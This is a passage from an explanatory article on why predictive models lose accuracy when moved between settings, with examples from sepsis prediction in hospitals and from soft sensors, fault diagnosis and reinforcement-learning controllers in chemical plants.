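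Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the label in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the revised Epic model in shadow mode at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and scored the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. Their results include the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is another name for PPV and recall for sensitivity, so the AUPRC is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. A model that guessed at random would have an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

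| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC and Sepsis-3 the best AUPRC, but Sepsis-3 has an advantage on AUPRC because it counts more patients as septic. Dividing each AUPRC by the prevalence puts SEP-1 ahead, at about 13 times chance, compared with 8 for Sepsis-3 and 5.5 for the surveillance definition. SEP-1's lead may seem odd, since the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. A likely reason is that SEP-1 starts from abnormal vital signs together with organ dysfunction, and the model's inputs include vital signs and laboratory values.

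The definition of sepsis also affects when onset is recorded. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under the surveillance definition, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 under SEP-1. An alert three hours after arrival could therefore come before onset under one definition and after it under another. If a hospital and a supplier used different definitions, comparing their AUROCs compares the definitions as well as the sites.

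### Inputs that record what clinicians do

Suppose a doctor suspects at 9:00 that a patient has an infection and orders antibiotics. By 11:00 the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. If the software uses the antibiotic order as an input and raises its score at 10:00, an evaluator who counts from 11:00 will credit it with an hour's warning, even though the doctor suspected the infection an hour before the score rose.

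The first Epic model used antibiotics in this way, which made it appear much more accurate. When researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, it was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Such inputs also make a model hard to move to another hospital, because a weight that suits one hospital's prescribing habits gives misleading predictions where those habits differ.

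The revised version depends less on clinicians' suspicions, though how much less is unclear. Wong and colleagues studied it at four health systems in 2026. When they moved the cutoff for predictions up to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta's team saw no loss of performance under Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions made before culture or antibiotic orders, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order.

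Clinicians often order lactate because they are already worried about a patient, so the drop could mean that much of the score's ability to rank patients appears only after that worry begins. The AUPRC rose to 0.38 in the same test, which suggests that the filter also changed the mix of patients, and this may explain part of the drop. The revised model's inputs still include medication administration, procedures and nursing assessments, which all depend on local practice.

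### The revised version at four health systems

The study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters. It was prospective, using scores that the software computed live at each site after that site switched to the revised version. Before the switch, each site had refitted the model's parameters to its own past patients. For each site, the investigators then found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

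| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six, academic and community | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis prevalence among scored encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases with onset in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
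| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |

On the same patients, the revised model did better than the original at every site and every threshold. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. But the revised model was tuned locally, while the original had fixed coefficients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new design from the effect of the tuning.

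Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. They found an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned sites, so the model is unlikely to be useless without tuning. Tuning may still help. Tuttle's team expected a tuned model to do better, but nobody knows what it would have scored on the same patients. Even with tuning, the four sites in the larger study got noticeably different results from the same product.

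### Different patients

Prevalence alone can change the meaning of an alert. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of encounters with sepsis, then

PPV = s·π / (s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π)).

At Oregon, the model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88. Among 10,000 encounters at Oregon's sepsis prevalence of 6.4%, it flags 384 patients with sepsis and 1,123 without it, so the PPV is about 25.5% (the study reports 26%, from unrounded figures). With the same sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, it would flag 108 patients with sepsis and 1,178 without it, for a PPV of about 8%. The PPV falls because there are almost three quarters fewer true alerts, while the number of false alerts barely changes.

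MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20% because the specificity there was 0.96 rather than 0.88, which offset most of the effect of the lower prevalence. Specificity was probably higher because patients without sepsis were easier to recognise there. Half of all encounters at MetroHealth lasted less than about five hours. Large academic centres treat more people with complicated illnesses, and a patient with cancer or failing kidneys can have abnormal blood counts and a fast pulse without any infection.

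Earlier work on the first version found the same pattern. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple conditions and cancer were more common. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. This is a problem for a screening tool, because the hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from finding it early.

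The mix of patients affected the AUROC at Mass General Brigham. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank a very ill inpatient above someone with a sprained ankle. Two hospitals could therefore run equally good models on equally ill inpatients and report different AUROCs just because one has a busier emergency department. Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

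Cases with early onset may be easier to detect, but they leave less time to act. Emory had a high AUROC and the largest share of cases with onset in the emergency department, and its median warning time was under two hours.

### Copying a threshold

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The size of the drop depends on how many patients with sepsis had scores that peaked between the two thresholds. If half of the sepsis patients flagged at 14 never reached 37, sensitivity would fall to 30%, and in 10,000 encounters the software would flag 123 of the 410 sepsis cases instead of 246. Staff would see fewer alerts and might think the model was working well.

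If Emory instead copied the threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases, but its specificity would drop below 0.94. Each percentage point of specificity lost would add about 96 false alerts per 10,000 encounters.

Scores from different hospitals are not directly comparable, even though they all run from 0 to 100. They are not probabilities, and Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Each site's tuning also changes the function that produces the score, so a 30 at Emory and a 30 at Michigan come from different models. Even the supplier's suggested threshold can therefore perform differently from site to site. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues, and at Tufts it gave a sensitivity of 62%. At the four tuned sites, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and at least 60% at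 the other three. Hospitals can avoid this problem by testing the model on their own data and using the results to choose a threshold.

### Different laboratories and record systems

A model can also fail because its inputs arrive late or in a different form. In its own tests, Epic found that the revised model's scores varied too much in the first hour of care if the patient had no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. It therefore advised users to disregard these scores, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count.

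Those exclusions removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The sensitivity of 0.60 applies only to the remaining cases, so the model gave a usable early flag for about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The harm may be smaller than it appears, because patients who met the criteria so quickly had probably already attracted a clinician's attention. Still, the difference between the hospitals has little to do with the fitted model. Hospitals vary in how fast they can draw blood and run the test, and a hospital with a slow laboratory would lose predictions even with the same software and the same patients.

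Differences between record systems can also cause a model to fail. Before Mass General Brigham could use the model, staff had to match each of its inputs to a field in the local health record. They treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air, which is sensible as long as nurses record oxygen in the expected field. If one ward used a different field, its patients on oxygen would be scored as if they were breathing room air, and their scores could be too low without any error message.

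### Shortcuts

Sometimes a model performs well in testing because it relies on signs of the hospital or the machine rather than signs of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection to that outcome, so it stops working when another hospital uses the model.

Studies of chest X-rays published between 2018 and 2021 made the problem widely known. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. A network could tell which source an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Because the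 pneumonia rates were so different, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUROC of about 0.86 without any information about the patient's lungs. The pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

To test this explanation, the team made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other. The model's results improved on images from those two sources but not on the images from Indiana, which is good evidence that the network was using the source of the image. The type of scanner can provide a similar signal even within one hospital. Staff often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the look of a portable image predicts severe illness.

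Many early COVID-19 detectors had a similar flaw, because their developers took positive and negative images from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models used text markers at the edge of the film and the position of the patient's shoulders, and did much worse on images from other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined models that used signs of a patient's age, sex or race as shortcuts. Correcting for these shortcuts made the models fairer on data like the training data, but the gain often did not carry over to new hospitals.

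Shortcuts are harder to see in a sepsis model, because there is no image to inspect. The model may, for example, rely on which tests are missing. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so developers often add a flag for each input that records whether staff measured it. This flag is informative among doctors who share those habits, but it becomes misleading at hospitals where doctors order tests differently.

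### BerlinICU: the site and the scoring method

Neural networks that predict sepsis lost much of their accuracy when they were moved from the United States to Germany. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied networks trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of US intensive care records, to 40,132 admissions at eight intensive care units of the Charité hospital in Berlin, without retraining them. Each hour, the networks estimated the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. Their AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

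Several of the mechanisms described above could have contributed. The Berlin patients were more often on drugs to support their blood pressure (43% against 13%), and sepsis was nearly twice as common among them. The Berlin records had no laboratory cultures, so Lichtner inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, which meant that the sepsis label was also defined differently. When Lichtner tested how well the scores predicted sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, the AUROC fell towards chance in Berlin, as expected, but stayed high on the American data. No clinical sign of sepsis should be visible four days early, so the networks may have learned a shortcut, such as general marks of poor health or habits of the original hospital. Lichtner did not test the networks without the missing-data flags, and earlier research on whether such flags harm generalisation gave mixed results.

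The networks beat logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, throughout the American test set, but in Berlin logistic regression matched or outperformed them at some prediction horizons.

The measured drop in performance also depended on how Lichtner scored the model. Continuous evaluation, which produced the figures of 0.84 and 0.67, includes every hourly prediction and counts it as a positive case if sepsis begins within six hours. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one prediction per patient, made six hours before onset, and gave 0.61 in Berlin. Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score and gave about the same result as continuous evaluation.

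All three need an end point for patients who never develop sepsis. An evaluator can follow these patients until discharge, when most are recovering and easy to classify, or pair each with a patient who has sepsis and stop at the same time after admission. This matching cut the continuous AUROC on the American data by 0.06 and left the Berlin figure almost unchanged, so the loss from moving the model shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. About a third of the apparent failure to generalise came from easy hours before discharge in the American data. Matching also raised the peak-score result in Berlin by 0.08. The same networks on the same Berlin patients could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.61 to roughly 0.75, depending on a choice that many published studies do not explain.

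Lichtner prefers to evaluate continuously until discharge, because staff monitor patients that way. This also gives a direct estimate of the alert burden. At a sensitivity of 80%, patients without sepsis triggered 0.25 alarms an hour on the American data (about 6 a day) and 0.55 in Berlin (about 13 a day). Suppressing repeat alarms for four hours reduced these to about 1.4 and 3.4 a day, still more than twice as many in Berlin.

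Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger effect of scoring method at Tufts, where the site and the model stayed the same. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger a false alert. In intensive care, the same method can understate performance. Lichtner's patients without sepsis had longer records, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high peak.

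The PPVs of 0.13 to 0.26 in the four-system study are also per encounter. The PPV of a single high score for sepsis within the next four hours was between 0.02 and 0.04. Staff would have to assess 24 high scores at Emory, and 69 at Michigan, to find one such case. This workload can lead clinicians to ignore alerts altogether. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. At Tufts it lowered the per-prediction AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

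### Sepsis Watch: a model that travelled well

Some models remain accurate when used at a new hospital. Duke Health in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model, for its own emergency department. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, higher than Epic's revised model achieved at most of its four sites.

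The setting probably explains part of this success. Emergency departments see many people who are plainly not septic, and the Mass General Brigham results show how much that can raise an AUROC. Community hospitals also treat fewer of the complicated patients whom sepsis models misclassify. The two best results in the four-system study came from health systems with community or safety-net hospitals, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. If so, Sepsis Watch moved from a harder setting to an easier one. Developers taking a sepsis model from a community hospital to a cancer centre could not expect the same success.

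Sepsis Watch may also be a better model than Epic's. Valan and colleagues' results don't rule that out, and consistently high figures at four sites are stronger evidence than high figures at one. Testing it on the same patients as Epic's model, or on inpatients at a large academic centre, would help to decide between the explanations. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an earlier account of the model's use at Duke, acknowledged that the study had not shown how well it would work outside the emergency department.

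The model was portable, but its alerts were still imprecise. Its AUPRC at the four Summa sites was only 0.177 to 0.252, which means that roughly one in six to one in four alerts would be correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

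## Why a model that works in one plant or operating condition can fail in another

Engineers usually fit a soft sensor to records from the column where they will use it, so they avoid many of the problems that hospitals have with models built elsewhere. But the column changes afterwards, and the model sometimes contributes to the change because its output moves the valves.

### How a plant changes

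A refinery buys crude oil from different fields, and a chemical plant's suppliers may change the composition of what they deliver. A new feed can cause covariate shift in a distillation column's temperatures and flows. It can also change the relation between temperature and purity, because two mixtures that boil at the same temperature can have different compositions.

Equipment also wears. Deposits build up on the surfaces of heat exchangers, which engineers call fouling. The heat an exchanger transfers is

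Q = U·A·ΔT,

where A is the surface area, ΔT is the temperature difference across it and U is a coefficient that falls as the deposits thicken. If U drops by 20%, the exchanger needs a temperature difference 25% larger to deliver the same heat. A model that infers the heat from ΔT, using the clean value of U, will then overestimate it by 25%.

An ageing catalyst is harder to model because operators compensate for it. As the catalyst loses activity, they raise the reactor temperature to keep the yield constant, so months of records may show temperature rising while yield stays flat. A model fitted to those records without a measure of the catalyst's age would estimate that temperature has almost no effect on yield. Maintenance reverses such changes abruptly. A model that engineers have adjusted for a fouled heat exchanger will be wrong in the other direction as soon as the exchanger is cleaned.

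Instruments drift too, so their readings can change even when the process does not. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor drift, feedstock changes, maintenance and a switch of control policy as reasons a soft sensor's estimates can slowly move away from the real process, even if engineers validated the sensor before deployment.

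Start-ups and shutdowns take equipment through temperatures, pressures and levels that it never reaches in normal production. The level transmitter at Texas City, for example, was most misleading during a start-up, when hot liquid had risen far above the range the transmitter could measure.

Units of the same design can also differ in their pipework, wear and duties. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2024) describes a trial on four pumps at two stations. The researchers expected a larger mismatch when they moved a fault-detection model between stations than between pumps at one station, because the stations' surroundings and operating regimes differed. After they adapted the model to each pump's own data, it gave early warning of a leak in one pump's secondary seal, with false alarms only 1% of the time. A leak in the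 same pump's primary seal soon after the repair was much harder to detect because the pump was running under unstable and very different conditions.

### What the records of a well-controlled plant leave out

Most chemical processes run at or near a steady state, as Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, point out. That is good for production and bad for learning. Suppose engineers fit a straight line relating impurity to temperature T from n laboratory samples, with measurement noise of variance σ². The variance of the fitted slope is

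σ² / (n · Var(T)).

If better control cuts the standard deviation of the temperature from 2 °C to 0.2 °C, engineers need 100 times as many samples to estimate the slope equally well. Years of stored readings may contain very little information about what happens a few degrees from the set point.

Feedback can also make the records misleading. Suppose a heater's temperature deviates from its target by

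y = g·u + d,

where u is the change in the steam valve's opening, g is the temperature rise per percentage point of opening, and d is the effect of a disturbance such as warmer feed. A simple controller responds with u = −K·y. Every recorded point then satisfies y = −u/K, whatever the value of g. Let g be 1 and K be 2. A disturbance that would have raised the temperature by 3 °C leaves it 1 °C high with the valve two points further closed. A model fitted to such records would predict that opening the steam valve by one point lowers the temperature by half a degree, when it actually raises it by one.

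Real records are rarely this bad, because noise, delays and set-point changes break up the pattern. Engineers can also move the valve to get better data. Hospital records can mislead for the same reason. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a model may associate treatment with worse outcomes.

### How feedback hides an error

A variable that never changed in training can have a large effect later. Suppose the soft sensor on a distillation column estimates the percentage of heavy impurity in the top product as

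impurity = 2 + 0.5 × (T − 100),

with T in °C. Engineers fitted it while the column ran at constant pressure. Adding pressure as an input would not have helped, because a model can't learn the effect of something that was the same in every record.

The set point is 2% impurity. Then the pressure falls slightly, and the same mixture boils 2 °C cooler.

| | Temperature | Soft sensor's reading | True impurity |
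|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure falls | 100 °C | 2% | 2% |
| Just after, before the controller responds | 98 °C | 1% | 2% |
| After the controller responds | 100 °C | 2% | 3% |

When the reading drops to 1%, the product appears purer than it needs to be, so the controller cuts the reflux. This lets more of the heavy component into the product and raises the temperature. The controller stops cutting the reflux when the reading returns to the 2% target, but the true impurity is now 3%.

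In advisory mode, the reading would have stayed at 1%, and an operator might have asked why. In closed loop, the controller removes that clue within minutes. The reflux flow is lower than before, but an easier feed could also lower it, so the drop does not prove that anything is wrong. The error would stay hidden until the next laboratory sample.

### Soft sensors over months of operation

According to Zong and colleagues, new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days after a soft sensor drifts. Meanwhile, the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules. Zong and colleagues propose an extra software layer that reads shift logs and maintenance records as well as process signals. A log entry about a new feedstock may be available long before there are enough laboratory results to measure the feedstock's effect.

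It is hard to tell from public data how quickly soft sensors lose accuracy. One standard data set comes from a debutanizer, a refinery column that separates butane from heavier liquid. The column needs a soft sensor because the butane is measured only further downstream, after a long delay. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) reports that this data set has 2,394 records from seven sensors. Even if the records were an hour apart, they would span only 100 days. Another common set, from a unit that recovers sulfur from waste gas, has 10,080 records, which would span one week at one record a minute. Neither is likely to cover a full cycle of fouling and cleaning, let alone the life of a catalyst.

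Researchers still rely on such data. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) tests a new type of soft sensor on the debutanizer set and on records from two other industrial units. Results like these are valuable because they come from real plants, but a good score on a short record is little evidence of how well a model will perform the following year.

### Moving a fault-diagnosis model between operating modes

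The best-documented tests of generalisation in process plants use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and makes two liquid products, G and H, from four gases. Its six operating modes combine three ratios of G to H with either a fixed or a maximum production rate. Researchers can introduce faults, such as a sticking valve or the loss of a feed, and test whether a learned model identifies them from the instrument readings.

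*Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues, 2023) uses that process to test how well models transfer between operating modes. The dataset has 17,289 samples, each containing 30 hours of readings from 34 signals. A classifier must decide whether the plant is healthy or has one of 28 faults, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

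Mode 2 differed most from the other modes in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. It was especially far from mode 5, which makes the same ratio of products at the maximum rate, so an engineer who judged similarity by the product alone would have missed the difference. Classifiers trained in other modes also did worst in mode 2.

*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) gives figures for a benchmark of the same size. The researchers trained a classifier on five modes and tested it on the sixth, then repeated the test after adapting the system with data from that mode. The last column shows the adaptation method with the highest average.

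| Mode left out of training | Ratio of G to H | Production rate | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | Fixed | 82.4% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 10/90 | Fixed | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| 3 | 90/10 | Fixed | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 50/50 | Maximum | 78.3% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 10/90 | Maximum | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| 6 | 90/10 | Maximum | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Average | | | 79.2% | 87.3% |

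Adaptation helps on average, but another method in the comparison lowered the accuracy in mode 2 from 67.0% to 58.2%. A real plant would also struggle to reproduce the gains. The researchers used 80% of the samples from the new mode for adaptation, or about 2,300 recordings, nearly all of them of faults, and a plant that has just started to make a new product has no such collection.

Two of Montesuma's choices make the original benchmark easier than real plant operation. One was to rescale each signal by its mean and spread within each mode. This removes part of the shift between modes in advance and requires statistics that a plant entering a new mode would not yet have. The other was to leave out simulations that ended early because a fault forced the plant to shut down, so the most disruptive events are missing.

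Failures are much larger in a harsher test. In *Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation* (2025), the training data included healthy operation in two modes, but each fault in only one of them. The models then had to recognise every fault in both modes, choosing from 16 possible answers. A standard neural network for time series was right 35.8% of the time on average across four such tasks, and only 14.6% of the time in the hardest. One likely reason is that the model learns a shortcut, as the chest X-ray models did. If certain faults appear only in mode 4 during training, the model learns to treat signs of mode 4 as evidence for those faults.

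The kind of error also matters, because an operator gets no warning of a fault that the model labels as healthy. In the hardest task, the best existing method was right 41.7% of the time, and it labelled many samples from six of the faults as healthy.

The researchers' own method averaged 96.9%. It creates artificial examples of each fault for the mode where that fault is missing from the data, based on how healthy operation differs between the two modes. When they added the artificial examples to the standard network's training data, its average rose from 35.8% to 92.2%, so most of its failure came from gaps in the data rather than from its design. The method assumes that aligning the mean and spread of the signals is enough to convert examples from one mode to another. This worked in the simulator and on a small physical test rig. Accuracy on the rig was 99.93%, but the model only had to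 distinguish two kinds of blockage from normal operation.

### Controllers that cause their own distribution shift

A learned controller directly affects the temperatures it will read next, unlike a soft sensor that only displays its estimates on a screen. If the controller makes an unusual move, the plant enters an unusual state, where the model has less training data and its next move is likely to be worse. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors can compound in this way once a controller departs from the actions in its training data.

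How quickly they compound depends on the process. Suppose the model's errors add a deviation ε at every step, and the process multiplies any existing deviation by a. After n steps the total is

ε·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = ε·(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1).

If ε is 0.1 °C and a is 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 1 °C. If a is 1.1, it reaches 5.7 °C after 20 steps and 44 °C after 40. Some reactors can behave as they would with a above 1. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes using Symbolic Machine Learning* (Amblard, Groll and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in ethylene oxide production, which releases heat. If cooling is inadequate, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, until nobody can bring the temperature back under control.

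### Controllers trained in a simulator

Trial and error on a live plant is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers often train reinforcement learning controllers in a simulator. The resulting policy, or decision rule, can exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Let C(π) be the true cost of running the plant with policy π, and let m(π) be the amount by which the simulator understates it. The simulated cost is then C(π) − m(π). Training selects the policy π̂ with the lowest simulated cost, while the best policy in reality is π*. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* in the simulator,

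C(π̂) − m(π̂) ≤ C(π*) − m(π*),

and therefore

C(π̂) − C(π*) ≤ m(π̂) − m(π*).

When a simulator is used to choose a policy, the chosen policy can perform worse than the best one by no more than the difference between the simulator's errors for the two. An error that is the same for every policy therefore does no harm, but a large error for one bad policy can do great harm even if the simulator is accurate for all the others.

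Suppose a simulator leaves out a side reaction that spoils the product at high temperature, and training compares three reactor temperatures.

| Temperature | True cost per tonne | Simulated cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | $100 | $100 |
| 180 °C | $96 | $95 |
| 190 °C | $110 | $88 |

Training selects 190 °C, which is the cheapest temperature in the simulator but the most expensive in practice. The simulator is almost exact at the other two temperatures, so an engineer who checked it against normal operation would have found little wrong. A longer search can produce a worse result, because it tries more policies and is more likely to find one for which the simulator is badly wrong.

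Most simulators assume that actions take effect at once, but real mechanical components take time to respond, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a test of a learned policy on a real tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. The policy controlled the plasma's rotation, and it followed its targets noticeably better when the researchers repeated the run in simulation, where the signals were smoother and the actuators had no delays. The policy still made coordinated adjustments on the real machine, so the mismatch reduced its performance without making it useless.

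A simulator that is accurate today will also go out of date as the real system changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) distinguishes this drift from errors in the simulator itself. *BALLAST* (2026) tests how drift affects a security scheme for industrial equipment. The scheme relies on a digital twin, a simulation run alongside the plant to forecast its behaviour. The researchers changed the pump and valve settings in the twin but not in the simulated plant. They concluded that the twin needs retraining once the two differ by more than about 15%, and estimated, but did not measure, that retraining would take two to four days. The test was done entirely in simulation, and the 15% threshold is specific to that system.

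Industry has been slow to adopt controllers trained with reinforcement learning. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these controllers can be sensitive to mismatches between model and plant, and that companies often cite safety concerns. One remedy is to fine-tune the controller on data from the real process. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for a stirred-tank reactor because a function learned from an imperfect model may not be the best one for the real reactor.

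Another remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy can't depend on any one set of values. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two studies that used it to transfer policies from simulation to real particle accelerators with little or no further training. Domain randomisation protects only against variations that the developers include. If every version of the reactor simulator above lacks the side reaction, varying its other parameters won't reveal the problem.

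### Controllers trained on plant records

Developers can avoid building a simulator by training a controller on the plant's historical data, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The controller learns without experimenting on the plant, which seems safer, but it also can't correct its mistakes by observing how the plant responds.

Many of these methods estimate Q(x, u), the total future cost of taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards

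φ + γ · min Q(x′, u′),

where φ is the cost recorded for that step, x′ is the state that followed, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The minimum is over every possible next action u′, including actions that nobody has ever tried in that state.

Cost estimates for untried actions are extrapolations, and taking the minimum selects the most optimistic one. Suppose ten untried actions each have a true cost of 10, and their estimates have independent random errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will average about 8.5. Training then carries this underestimate back to earlier states. If the same thing happened at every step with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the underestimates would add up to about 15, more than the true cost of 10.

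A controller trained only on historical records may overestimate the value of an action. It cannot correct the estimate by trying the action and observing the result, as a controller that learns by interacting with the process would. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes gross overestimates that policies learn to exploit. *HOFLON* (2025) adds that the usual techniques for stabilising training, or vast amounts of data, reduce such overestimates only slightly.

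The main response is to be pessimistic about anything unfamiliar. Bloor and colleagues describe conservative Q-learning, which raises the estimated cost of actions missing from the records and lowers the estimated cost of those that operators took. A parameter sets the strength of this effect. If it is too weak, the controller may still choose a bad action that nobody tried, and if it is too strong, the controller does little more than imitate the operators and the plant gains nothing.

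Developers would like to know from the same records whether a new policy is better before they use it. The standard method reweights each past run by how likely the new policy was to produce it. If π(u | x) is the probability that the new policy takes action u in state x, and π₀(u | x) is the same probability for the old controller, the weight for a run is the product over all its steps of

π(u | x) / π₀(u | x).

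Bloor and colleagues point out that this method fails for most industrial controllers, which always respond to a given state in the same way. Suppose the old controller opened a valve to 42% and the new one would have opened it to 45%. The new controller had no chance of choosing 42%, so the run gets a weight of zero and provides no information. The method also assumes that the plant still behaves as it did when the records were made.

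Records of start-ups and changes of product are more informative, because the plant moves through many states and operators handle them differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) reports that HOFLON, a method that learns from these records, outperformed both an established offline method and the best historical runs on a reactor start-up and a change of paper grade. The paper is a follow-up study that tests, in a simulated plant, a version of HOFLON using Gaussian processes, which estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. A few groups have trained controllers on records and then fine-tuned them on real equipment. Bloor and colleagues describe one such controller that regulated acidity in an open algae reactor, with better tracking and less control effort.

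### Physics-based models and conventional controllers

An engineer might reply that a plant obeys known laws, and that a model which includes them should extrapolate better than one fitted only to data. A hybrid model, also called a gray-box model, combines the two. In one simple form,

ŷ = f(x) + h(x),

where f comes from physical equations and h is a learned correction. In the pressure example, f could contain the equation that relates boiling point to pressure. It would compensate for the 2 °C change even though the pressure had never varied in the training data, and the reading would stay at 2%.

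This works only if the plant measures the variable that changed and the equations include it. The same hybrid would still pass on the error of a drifting thermometer. The learned correction can also become unreliable in new conditions and may make a good physical estimate worse.

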